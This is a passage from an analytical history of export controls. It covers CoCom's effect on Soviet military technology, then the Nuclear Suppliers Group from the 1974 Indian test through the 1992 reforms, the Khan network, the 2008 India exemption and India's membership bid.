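Members of Congress responded by smashing Toshiba radios with hammers on the steps of the Capitol. According to Marks, a 1988 trade law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from importing anything into the United States for three years, and barred both firms and the Toshiba parent company from US government business for the same period. Galeev and Sastry describe a full ban on Toshiba imports, but in Marks's more detailed account the parent company lost only its government business. The law also let the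 attorney general sue foreign violators for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Galeev and Sastry believe that rivalry with Japanese technology companies partly explains the harsh response, and they know of no other evasion case that drew such a strong one from the United States.

Marks reports an estimate that the affair could have cost the Pentagon as much as $8 billion for new ways of tracking quieter submarines. This is an upper figure, and members of Congress who wanted tough penalties had every reason to repeat it. The whole problem is also attributed to one sale, although the Soviets had other help. The Pentagon's 1985 white paper, published two years before the propellers became a scandal, listed a Western acoustic spectrum analyser that the GRU had acquired for quieting submarines. The milling machines probably did real damage, but nobody can say how much of the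 $8 billion they account for.

### How large a lead the controls preserved

Maurice Mountain estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, having directed the Pentagon's export control effort, but even he did not credit the controls with the whole lead.

In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense said that the Western lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had since fallen to between four and six, largely because of diverted equipment. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If both were right about the same lead, it shrank by at least five years between the mid-1970s and 1978 and then by no more than one year by 1985. They probably measured different things, with one perhaps covering electronics in general and the other only chips.

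Both estimates came from the Defense Department, and each suited its author's argument. Mountain's suggested that controls worked, while the 1985 estimate suggested that leaks were dangerous and controls should be tighter. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, presented the white paper and told reporters that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union." The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985) reported that the CIA had directed the study. The paper was unsigned, but Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the CIA, told the recipient of a copy in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the graphics and style might look familiar. The CIA had been warning about Soviet acquisition for years.

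Some of the white paper's own evidence points to a smaller effect than Weinberger suggested. In a given year, collectors fully or partly met only about a third of the VPK's requests, which the Pentagon took as a strong sign that Western controls and security were having an effect. The Pentagon also claimed that Western documents and hardware had cut up to two years from advanced weapons projects and up to five from those at an early stage. Documents on the American F-18 fighter saved the Soviets an estimated five years in developing a radar. Yet the time it took to bring an advanced weapon into service had stayed about the same. The Soviets seem to have used the help to build better weapons rather than build them sooner.

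The most cautious judgement came from the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Unlike the Pentagon and the CIA, he had no programme to defend or expand. He didn't estimate how many years the delay lasted, which makes his claim harder to test but more believable given the evidence.

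### A target that struggled to use what it got

To judge from these estimates what CoCom achieved, we would need to know how large the gap would have been without it. Lind and Mastanduno argue that it would have been large anyway, because the Soviet Union had reasonable access to Western technology but its economy could not absorb what it obtained or spread it between factories. They cite the historian Chris Miller, who argues that copying meant the Soviets would always be behind, because the technology had moved on by the time they had reproduced a Western production plant.

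The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) studied legal Soviet imports of Western plant and equipment for civilian industry. In the chemical industry, Soviet projects took an average of 6.7 years to get from the first enquiry about a contract to the start of production, compared with 3.1 to 3.8 years in the West. The embargo cannot explain most of that delay, because the purchases were legal.

The CIA blamed the Soviet system. Managers earned bonuses by meeting output targets, and installing new machinery disrupted output. Factories paid almost nothing for capital, so they lost little by leaving expensive equipment idle. Officials also kept production managers away from foreign suppliers, who could have shown them how the machines worked. Some managers were so reluctant to rely on their own judgement that British exporters of chemical equipment had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify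 using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

Soviet organisations also competed for the same goods. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

This makes it hard to credit CoCom with the whole gap, but the argument is weaker for military technology, which was CoCom's main concern. The CIA found that imports for high-priority sectors such as defence usually got special handling and that Soviet industry absorbed them promptly, so absorption was weakest in civilian industry. By the Pentagon's account, most Soviet chips could be traced to Western originals. One was a modified Intel processor, and the Soviets had copied even the American part number. Soviet missiles and other weapons had used copied chips since the mid-1970s.

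Controls may also have made it harder for Soviet factories to absorb Western technology. A factory that buys a machine openly can get training, spare parts and repairs from the maker, but a factory with a smuggled machine usually can't. The Leningrad shipyard was unusual in getting years of software support along with its illegal machines. If the embargo denied most other buyers that kind of help, the controls caused some of the Soviet failure to use Western technology.

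The evidence therefore supports little more than Hanson's "probably." CoCom very likely slowed the Soviet military in some fields, but the size of the gap with the West is poor evidence of how much CoCom slowed it, because the Soviet economy would have produced a large gap without any embargo.

### What Western exporters and alliances paid

The United States kept stricter rules than its allies and enforced them more diligently. Lind and Mastanduno write that American firms lost profits and market share to European and Japanese competitors as a result, while the Soviet military went on acquiring advanced technology. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, and much of it was in goods that CoCom did not control. The direct losses therefore could not have been very large for most exporters, though some firms depended heavily on Soviet orders.

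Some of the controls that lost companies sales added little security. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers, even though, as The Economist noted, anyone could buy them in a thousand different places. The Carter and Reagan administrations also tightened controls to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the trial of a dissident or the invasion of Afghanistan, and sometimes loosened them as a reward. American and foreign companies complained that the resulting uncertainty made it hard to sign contracts and manage trading relationships.

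American rules also applied to foreign products that contained American components, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to design those components out. The clearest figures date from after CoCom ended. Between 1998 and 2005, when the US strictly controlled satellite technology, American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 per cent. Lind and Mastanduno blame the controls, although a fall that large may have had other causes too.

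The most serious dispute with allies was over a Soviet pipeline project that European governments supported. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States, acting outside CoCom, imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign companies. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said the policy was causing layoffs in Britain and that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister warned that it might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. European governments eventually told their firms to ignore the embargo and fulfil their Soviet contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

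## The Nuclear Suppliers Group from 1974 to 1991: a small start that stalled

India exploded its first nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974, using plutonium made in CIRUS, a reactor from Canada. Canada agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and in 1956 the United States agreed to provide the heavy water it needed to run. India separated the plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, a step called reprocessing that yields material for bombs.

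India had promised Washington that it would use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a telegram from the day of the test, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) wrote that Washington had warned India in 1970 that it did not count explosives as a peaceful use. India disagreed, and its suppliers had kept little power to enforce their view. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) states that CIRUS came with no safeguards, while *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) describes the Canadian and American safeguards as weak. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

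The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, already required IAEA safeguards on any nuclear material and specialised equipment that members supplied to states without nuclear weapons. The treaty did not say which equipment, so from 1971 a committee of exporters led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger worked out the first Trigger List. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the Zangger Committee required a buyer to promise not to make explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on the items, and demand the same terms from anyone it passed them on to.

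France had refused to sign the treaty, so it did not belong to the committee and had no duty to follow its rules. Two months before the Indian test, American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the rules too if they expected France to sell the same items without safeguards. The committee could not easily bring France in because the committee's authority came from the treaty. Charles Van Doren, a US arms control official, later told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty. The committee's list also covered only materials and equipment, not the knowledge needed to build a plant.

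### Choosing seven suppliers

The United States could not solve this by tightening its own rules, because its customers could increasingly buy from other countries. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar 2019) reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 18 per cent in the late 1970s, while West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. In July 1974 the United States stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign reactors, which gave both countries another reason to develop and sell their own technology.

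Kissinger decided in August 1974 to bring the main suppliers together. He did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and thought that many other countries had more to fear from new nuclear powers than it did. His advisers offered him a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states or a large, public conference. He chose the first, probably because fewer governments would find it easier to agree. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

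The Soviet Union exported little nuclear equipment at the time, but it could become a large supplier. It had co-sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had followed non-proliferation norms in its nuclear dealings. American officials wondered whether it would object to being the only communist state among American allies. They could reassure it that the group would grow and could include Soviet allies.

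France was harder to recruit and mattered more. West Germany would join only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought the same was probably true of Japan. If France had refused, the group could have been left without three of its seven members.

### What France asked for

French officials feared they would be joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or that the others would isolate them and make France look like a "renegade". In April 1975 their foreign minister set out his terms. The group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and exempt any contract France had already signed. Each government would carry out the decisions itself and could withdraw at any time. France had also said from the start that it would not agree to any institution to formalise the results, and its officials told the British they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology.

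Kissinger gave the assurances, and the suppliers met in London on 25 April. The French had predicted that the result would be the least common denominator. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department's George Vest replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

France had its own reasons to take part. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected the day after the Indian test, worried more about proliferation than his predecessors had and wanted better relations with Washington. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the French atomic energy commission wanted to keep exporting.

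The United States also offered France concessions, some of which meant relaxing CoCom's controls. In September 1975 the State Department was ready to let France sell reactors to the Soviet Union, which required CoCom's approval, and wanted French restraint on sensitive nuclear exports in return. The following May, Kissinger advised President Ford to let an American firm sell France a supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme, partly to encourage the same restraint. Sarkar acknowledges that some scholars might attribute such favours to generally warmer relations, but in these cases American officials linked them to nuclear exports in their own memos.

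### What the guidelines required

The suppliers completed their guidelines in November 1975 and later published them in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). According to the covering letters, governments wanted to prevent suppliers from winning orders by asking for weaker safeguards. The rules applied only to sales to states without nuclear weapons, which benefited the four nuclear-armed members.

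To buy a reprocessing plant, such a state had to give a formal government assurance that ruled out any nuclear explosive device, so it could not repeat India's argument about peaceful explosions. It also had to accept IAEA safeguards on the plant and agree with the seller on how well to guard it against theft.

Because the buyer might copy the plant, the safeguards also covered copies. If the buyer built another plant that used the same basic process and started it up within an agreed period of at least 20 years, the suppliers would presume that it used the imported technology. The buyer would then have to let inspectors in, even if it claimed that its own engineers had designed the second plant.

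Reprocessing and uranium enrichment are the two ways to get material for a bomb. The guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling plants for either and to encourage joint international ownership, but they did not define restraint. The United States had wanted to make supplier involvement in such plants compulsory, but other members strongly opposed this. The rule for enrichment plants was more definite, requiring the buyer to get the supplier's consent before enriching uranium above 20 per cent.

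The buyer needed the original supplier's consent to pass the plant or its technology to a third country, and the third country had to give the same assurances. If a buyer exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards agreement, the suppliers would consult and might end nuclear trade with it. Until they had finished consulting, none was to undercut the others' response.

These rules were stricter than the Zangger Committee's, but some members could not fully apply them. When members sent the guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each wrote that they still lacked the laws to control technology transfers.

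The larger weakness was that safeguards covered only what the buyer had imported and anything it produced with or copied from those imports. In 1975 Canada argued for full-scope safeguards, which would have covered the buyer's other nuclear facilities too. The British believed that four of the seven suppliers supported this and that two more would accept it if France did. France said this would be "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on buyers, which it could hardly do when it had itself rejected the treaty. Because the group decided by consensus, France's objection blocked the proposal.

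Kissinger did not back Canada because he did not want to lose France. The British suggested a compromise under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but the suppliers agreed only to reconsider the question later. The Soviet bloc supported full-scope safeguards. In 1978 the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany all wrote to the IAEA in favour of them, and Poland and Czechoslovakia said they would require them for their own exports.

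### From seven governments to fifteen

By June 1975 Britain and the United States were already discussing new members. Britain wanted to add the Netherlands, its partner alongside West Germany in the uranium enrichment company Urenco. The Americans agreed in principle but feared that a newcomer would reopen everything the seven had settled. The Dutch might also insist on selling enrichment technology only to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France would have called discriminatory. But the French delegation also thought expansion was necessary to maintain discipline, according to a British record catalogued as *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758* (2023).

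In November 1975 the seven agreed to invite countries that had asked to join, that supplied or might supply nuclear goods, or that were likely to share the group's aims. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Czechoslovakia and East Germany joined on this basis in 1976. The group considered inviting Australia because it could supply uranium, but decided that doing so would mean inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too.

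Poland and Switzerland received invitations in June 1976. Switzerland waited to join until it had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but by January 1978 it was one of the fifteen governments that sent the guidelines to the IAEA. Members also discussed inviting Austria, Finland, Ireland and Luxembourg but did not do so at once. Brazil posed a different problem because the United States was already talking to it about proliferation and did not want the Soviet Union listening in.

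The suppliers even discussed admitting customer countries, perhaps including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. Admitting them would have made it harder to accuse the group of being a cartel, but it would also have given them a veto over the conditions on their own purchases.

### Why the meetings stopped

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and concentrated on stopping the spread of reprocessing. His administration set up a separate study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which buyers as well as suppliers could join. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart that the study had kicked the argument over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

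American diplomats had meanwhile dropped Kissinger's caution and were pressing the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still refused, and French officials talked of leaving the group or opposing further meetings because they said its work was complete. At the last full meeting, on 20 and 21 September 1977, members agreed to publish the guidelines, partly to answer complaints from developing countries that the group was a secret cartel. Nye had told the British that publishing the rules and taking in new members might strengthen the French case for stopping.

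Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting. France replied that another meeting would revive the suspicion that the suppliers were ganging up on everyone else. Some officials also thought it better to wait until after a treaty review conference due in 1980.

These reasons explain a pause of about three years better than they explain a gap that lasted until March 1991. The fuel study ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical fix for proliferation, and the suppliers still did not meet. France's refusal to accept a standing institution probably prolonged the gap. The suppliers had no secretariat or annual meeting, so someone had to call them together, and no one did for more than thirteen years. CoCom's delegates, by contrast, met in Paris every week, even when their governments were quarrelling.

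The guidelines remained in use. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) lists further letters about them from Australia in March 1978 and Finland in March 1980, so other governments were still interested after the meetings ended.

### The cancelled reprocessing plant

France's decision not to finish a reprocessing plant in Pakistan was a real success that is sometimes linked with the group, but the sale remained a matter for direct talks between governments. A French firm had signed the contract in 1974, and France's terms for joining the group protected existing contracts.

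The Ford administration pressed both countries. In September 1975 France said it would not cancel the sale but would not stop the Americans from persuading Pakistan to give it up. This suited Giscard because, if Pakistan withdrew, his government would not have to compensate the French nuclear industry and he would not seem to have given in to Washington. South Korea cancelled a similar French contract in January 1976 under American pressure, but Pakistan refused to cancel its own.

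France eventually withdrew, and Stewart writes that it told Pakistan in March 1977. American telegrams published by the National Security Archive (2011) show that the French government regarded the deal as dead by September 1978, but would not say so in writing because it feared its opponents at home. The French left the plant little more than an empty shell, and Pakistan began looking for equipment to finish it.

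American pressure and Giscard deserve most of the credit for France's restraint, but the group may have helped indirectly. Giscard created a council to supervise the atomic energy commission's foreign sales and bring French export policy into line with the London guidelines. France also announced that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants. French officials who wanted restraint could cite the guidelines against those who wanted to export. West Germany accepted the same guidelines but kept its 1975 agreement to supply nuclear technology to Brazil.

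### Pakistan's inverters

By then Pakistan was working on enrichment, which did not depend on the French plant. The engineer A. Q. Khan, whose network later sold nuclear technology to other countries, had supplied Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the programme and bought parts through his contacts among Urenco's European suppliers.

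Many of these parts were dual-use items, which the Trigger List did not cover. One was the inverter, which controls the frequency of an electric current. Factories use inverters to run ordinary motors, but centrifuges need a kind that works at an unusually high frequency. British officials called such goods "grey area" items. Treating every order as suspicious would damage British trade, but believing every plausible explanation might mean supplying a bomb programme.

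Sources differ on when Britain noticed what Pakistan was doing. Stewart says that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters for enrichment, but he cites an American memo of March 1978. The National Security Archive puts the discovery only some months before November 1978. If the later date is right, Britain took months rather than years to act. Either way, it acted too late to stop at least one shipment.

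In October 1978 an official at Britain's trade department doubted that export controls would work and worried about their effect on other trade, but saw no other practical way to stop the inverters from reaching Pakistan. A British note from that year, catalogued as *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), argued that Britain also had to make sure Pakistan did not order them elsewhere. Otherwise Pakistan would still get its inverters and the British manufacturer would have lost the sale for nothing.

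Officials therefore sorted the possible suppliers into three categories. They believed that the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland made suitable inverters. Six more countries, including Japan, Sweden and Italy, could probably make them. Countries in the third category, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil, might be able to if they tried. Britain banned its exports in November and individually asked other governments, mostly those in the first two categories, to take similar steps.

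Several governments were reluctant. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on the Trigger List. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such plans and was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology in West Germany.

Stewart blames the slow response on the lack of a forum, and thinks the group would probably have coordinated dual-use controls if it had kept meeting. This seems right about a general list of sensitive goods, but less so about the immediate problem of Pakistan. Britain chose not to approach the Soviet Union, a member of the group, because it feared that Moscow would use the information to draw Pakistan closer. France preferred informal approaches. Even if the group had met regularly, Britain might not have raised Pakistan there. A dual-use list would also have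 needed every member's consent, including West Germany's.

In 1981 Britain proposed common controls on centrifuge components, but it took the proposal to the Zangger Committee rather than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The committee had more members and a basis in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so developing countries had less reason to call it a cartel. But its mandate covered only equipment specially made for nuclear use, and the controls it adopted were narrow.

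The United States relied on diplomatic protests. By August 1981 it had sent about 300 to governments whose firms were dealing with Pakistani buyers. Richard Williamson, an official at the US arms control agency, reported that they had been "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. Switzerland had stopped a supply of centrifuge rotors, and France had stopped a supply of bellows, another centrifuge part, but only after 1,000 had gone through. West Germany had needed repeated protests before it halted exports of inverters and other items. Williamson was judging his own agency's campaign, and by Stewart's account Pakistan had working centrifuges as early as 1978. The protests probably made the programme slower and more expensive, as American officials had hoped once they doubted they could stop it.

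Some of Pakistan's help may have come from China, which neither the group nor the protests reached. In 1978 the State Department did not believe that China would assist a Pakistani bomb programme, but according to press reports in 2009, China had begun doing so in 1976.

Iraq exploited the same gap on a large scale in the 1980s by buying dual-use goods and starting to make the listed equipment itself. Full-scope safeguards would not have been enough to prevent this, because Iraq, as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had already agreed to inspection of all its nuclear material. It hid the programme from the inspectors, and its suppliers had no common list of dual-use goods to check orders against.

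The discovery of Iraq's programme brought the suppliers back together in The Hague in March 1991, and they agreed on a dual-use list the following year. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group that drafted it, said officials had known about the problem before Iraq, but that the Gulf War gave the work the support it needed for an early agreement.

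## The Nuclear Suppliers Group since 1991: stricter rules, more members and exemptions

The Hague meeting opened on 5 March 1991, days after the Gulf War ended. United Nations inspectors had not yet entered Iraq, where they uncovered most of its secret nuclear programme over the following months. The suppliers already knew enough about Iraq's purchases to be worried. The discovery of the programme's full size probably did more to secure the 1992 reforms than to bring about the Hague meeting.

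Stewart gives two other reasons for the timing. The first was that in 1990 a committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had called for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. It also wanted governments to coordinate controls on items the treaty did not cover, such as tritium, a gas that increases the power of nuclear weapons. The second was that CoCom was taking some nuclear-related goods off its lists as the Cold War ended.

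Moscow's representative to the IAEA told British diplomats that the group should not return in its old form and should include large customers such as India. The suppliers called the Hague meeting informal partly to placate Moscow. When Britain checked with the government in Moscow, it learned that the government regretted the absence of emerging suppliers but welcomed the group's return.

### What changed by 1992

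France had blocked full-scope safeguards in the 1970s, but by March 1991 it was letting others know that it could accept them, and in June it announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stewart thinks France's old policy of independence made less sense after the Cold War and was damaging its credibility on disarmament. The United States and Germany already demanded full-scope safeguards under their own rules, so France's change removed the main obstacle to the group adopting them.

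At a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The rule did not affect the members' trade with one another, because all of them had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or were about to, as France formally did four months later. It mainly affected the few states outside the treaty, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel, which the treaty counts as non-nuclear-weapon states even if they have built nuclear weapons.

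The members allowed two exceptions. A supplier could sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the safety of an existing facility depended on the sale. It could also honour contracts it had already signed, although members expected to make these comply with the rule as soon as possible. Russia later cited both exceptions when it supplied India, and China cited earlier commitments when it supplied Pakistan.

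The dual-use list took longer to negotiate. The Hague meeting set up a working group, which met four times over nine months and finished in January 1992. Members raised national and commercial interests over many items. Britain's Ministry of Defence worried that some members would also apply the controls to nuclear-armed states, which could make it harder to buy parts for Britain's own weapons. By February the members had reached consensus on a separate list with its own guidelines, and they adopted it in Warsaw.

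The new list covered high-frequency inverters like those Pakistan had bought in the 1970s. The exporter's government has to judge whether an inverter is likely to end up in a weapons programme or a nuclear plant that inspectors cannot visit. Unlike a reactor sale, the sale of an inverter does not require full-scope safeguards.

The members also agreed to meet at least once a year, exchange information and notify one another when they refused a licence. These notices circulated slowly, which gave a buyer time to try another country, so the members moved towards a computerised system. They could not agree on a stricter rule for selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, so they kept the old promise to "exercise restraint". They did not adopt specific criteria for these sales until 2011, when they began to require, among other things, that the buyer belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

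### From 26 members to 48

The group had grown while it wasn't meeting, from 15 members in early 1978 to 26 when it reconvened, because governments could join by telling the IAEA that they would follow the guidelines. The table follows the group's own membership list.

| Period | Who joined | Members at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to March 1991 | Mostly European states, plus Australia | 26 |
| Later in 1991 to 1997 | Austria, Argentina, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea, Brazil, Ukraine and Latvia; Czechoslovakia became two members | 35 |
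| 2000 to 2005 | Belarus, Cyprus, Slovenia, Turkey, Kazakhstan, China, Estonia, Lithuania, Malta and Croatia | 45 |
| 2009 to 2013 | Iceland, Mexico and Serbia | 48 |

When a government applies to join, members consider whether it can supply listed items, including items that only pass through its territory. According to The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015), they also consider whether it already follows the guidelines and enforces export controls through its own laws, and whether it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. Members weigh these factors but need not treat any as decisive. Brazil, for instance, joined the group in 1996, two years before it joined the treaty, but it had already accepted a regional ban on nuclear weapons and inspection of all its nuclear material.

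Some of the new members had little to export. European Union policy was for all its members to take part. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, quotes an official from a reactor-exporting country who called a few of them "not real nuclear suppliers". He argues that countries with small nuclear industries are freer to take positions of principle. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand did so when the larger suppliers later wanted to trade with India.

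China was a different kind of recruit because it had nuclear weapons, a growing reactor industry and a history of helping Pakistan. It met at least one of the admission factors on paper. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) describes regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports that the government had issued since the 1990s. When China joined in 2004, it told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for two reactors at Chashma that it had sold to Pakistan, but it did not mention plans to sell more reactors.

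### The Khan network's sales

A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, drawing on suppliers he had used for Pakistan's programme. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where a search found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over its equipment and a bomb design, also from the network.

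A Malaysian firm, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts on the ship and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The order came through a businessman in Dubai, where the network had a trading company. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and both had weak export controls. But workshops in Turkey, a member since 2000, supplied electrical equipment for the centrifuges, and a company in South Africa, a member since 1995, built the piping that would have carried uranium gas through the centrifuges. Swiss and German engineers helped organise the work.

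So only part of this supply came from countries outside the group. If Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had joined, they would have needed working export laws, and their officials might have stopped some of the shipments. Yet Turkey and South Africa had such laws and did not stop their firms in time. The network also split the work among countries, so any licensing office that reviewed an order would have seen only some tubes or pipework.

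Governments responded partly through the United Nations. In April 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member, whether or not it belongs to the group, to pass and enforce laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The group added its own catch-all control the following month. The resolution gave countries outside the group a reason to use the group's lists, and Hibbs reports that some of them now want to influence what those lists contain. Some governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, which consists largely of developing countries, criticised the resolution.

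### Russian sales to India

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union generally cooperated on nuclear exports. Hibbs quotes a participant who recalled an understanding that "we would keep our politics out of the NSG". That was fairly easy while the group held no full meetings, but the two governments also worked together on specific cases. Both pursued a West German exporter who was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan under false declarations. Moscow then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water in lots just below the 1,000 kilograms at which the suppliers' controls began to apply.

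This cooperation weakened when Russia decided to sell power reactors to India, which did not accept full-scope safeguards. Russia argued that it had committed to the sale in a 1988 agreement, four years before the new rule. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract for the reactors. Russia provided none, and the sale went ahead.

In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur in India, saying that they needed it to operate safely. Nearly every other member thought that this broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the deliveries in 2004. It resumed them in 2006 using the same argument and met little opposition. The rule had not changed, but by then the United States was itself preparing to sell nuclear technology to India.

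The equipment in these sales was still inspected, because the reactors at Tarapur and the new Russian ones were all under IAEA safeguards. But Russia had given up the power to demand inspections of India's other nuclear facilities, and securing such inspections was the purpose of the 1992 rule.

### The 2008 exemption for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would negotiate an agreement on civilian nuclear trade. American firms could not sell India reactors without one, and the agreement could not take effect unless the suppliers exempted India from the full-scope safeguards rule. The American government wanted the sales, but also a closer partnership with India to balance China. Hibbs notes that some American participants said so openly from 2006.

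American officials first considered asking the group to waive the rule if India met specific criteria. The United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell reactors to India, then insisted on a unique exemption without criteria. China asked for "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal treatment for Pakistan. The exemption covered India alone, so it gave Pakistan no criteria that it could work towards meeting later.

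India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under permanent IAEA safeguards. It chose which were civilian, and its plan covered 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. It also promised to:

- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not already have it;
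- bring its export controls into line with the group's guidelines;
- support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

None of this opened its weapons programme to inspection, and the moratorium remained India's own policy, which it could change.

The suppliers first considered the exemption for India in Vienna in August 2008 and could not agree. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the resistance, and the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland shared some of their doubts. Critics wanted the exemption to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology and to end automatically if India tested a weapon. American officials put diplomatic pressure on the reluctant governments. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test, and the next day the group granted the exemption by consensus. Under the final text, any member can call for consultations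 if circumstances require them, but an Indian test would not end the exemption automatically.

Opponents thought India's exemption damaged the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Bromley and Brockmann (2025) describe as a delicate balance between disarmament, preventing the spread of weapons and sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Most of the treaty's members had given up the option of building a bomb, and India was getting the technology without doing so. Critics also argued that importing fuel for civilian reactors would leave India more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because India does not publish how much material it makes for bombs.

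Defenders replied that the old rule had not made India disarm or accept full-scope safeguards, whereas the exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection. They could also point out that India had not run a sales network like Khan's. The major suppliers also argued that the group could not stay effective in the long run without every state with nuclear weapons and sensitive nuclear technology. On this view, India's promise to follow the guidelines mattered more than another decade of refusing to sell to it.

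The defenders seem right that India was unlikely to accept full-scope safeguards, but they are less convincing about the exemption's effect on the rule. The rule still formally applies to every other non-nuclear-weapon state, and no other country has received an exemption. However, the members had shown that an outsider with enough commercial and strategic value could get one without giving up its weapons. Russia's resumed fuel deliveries suggest that this was already making it harder to maintain objections two years before the group voted.

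The commercial results came slowly. The American company Westinghouse negotiated the outline of a deal for six reactors that might have been worth more than $20 billion, and Électricité de France planned six more. Indian forecasts of a tenfold increase in nuclear capacity by 2020 had encouraged the suppliers, but Hibbs calls those forecasts unfounded.

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

In 2010 China disclosed that it would sell Pakistan two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Like Russia, it told the group that an earlier agreement allowed the sale. The United States objected, and China did not show that it had signed a commercial contract before joining the group in 2004. The other members eventually stopped pursuing the matter at meetings, and China later built more reactors at Chashma and Karachi.

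China may have timed the announcement to follow India's exemption. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to sell more reactors but would not announce them until the American agreement with India was in force. This suggests the exemption made the sales easier for China to defend politically, although it does not show that China would otherwise have cancelled them. China's nuclear industry also wanted to prove it could export reactors, and Pakistan, an important ally, could offer China's navy access to a port on the Arabian Sea.

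The new reactors were also under IAEA safeguards. Hibbs found that most members thought both the Russian and the Chinese sales departed from the guidelines, but officials were broadly confident that no member would willingly send Trigger List items to a state seeking the bomb. The group had trouble enforcing its condition of sale on two of its largest suppliers, though there is much less evidence that either used its membership to spread weapons technology.

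China's admission was therefore a partial gain. China accepted full-scope safeguards as the general rule and had to explain its sales to the other members. It would not have had to do either as an outsider. But it kept supplying the one customer to which the safeguards rule mattered most.

### India's application for membership

The 2008 exemption allowed India to buy from the suppliers but gave it no vote on their rules. The members began discussing India's admission in 2011, with American support, and India formally applied in May 2016, as did Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both bids failed because neither country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That was the formal objection, but the group had not always required members to join the treaty. France had belonged to the group for years while outside the treaty, and Brazil had for a shorter time.

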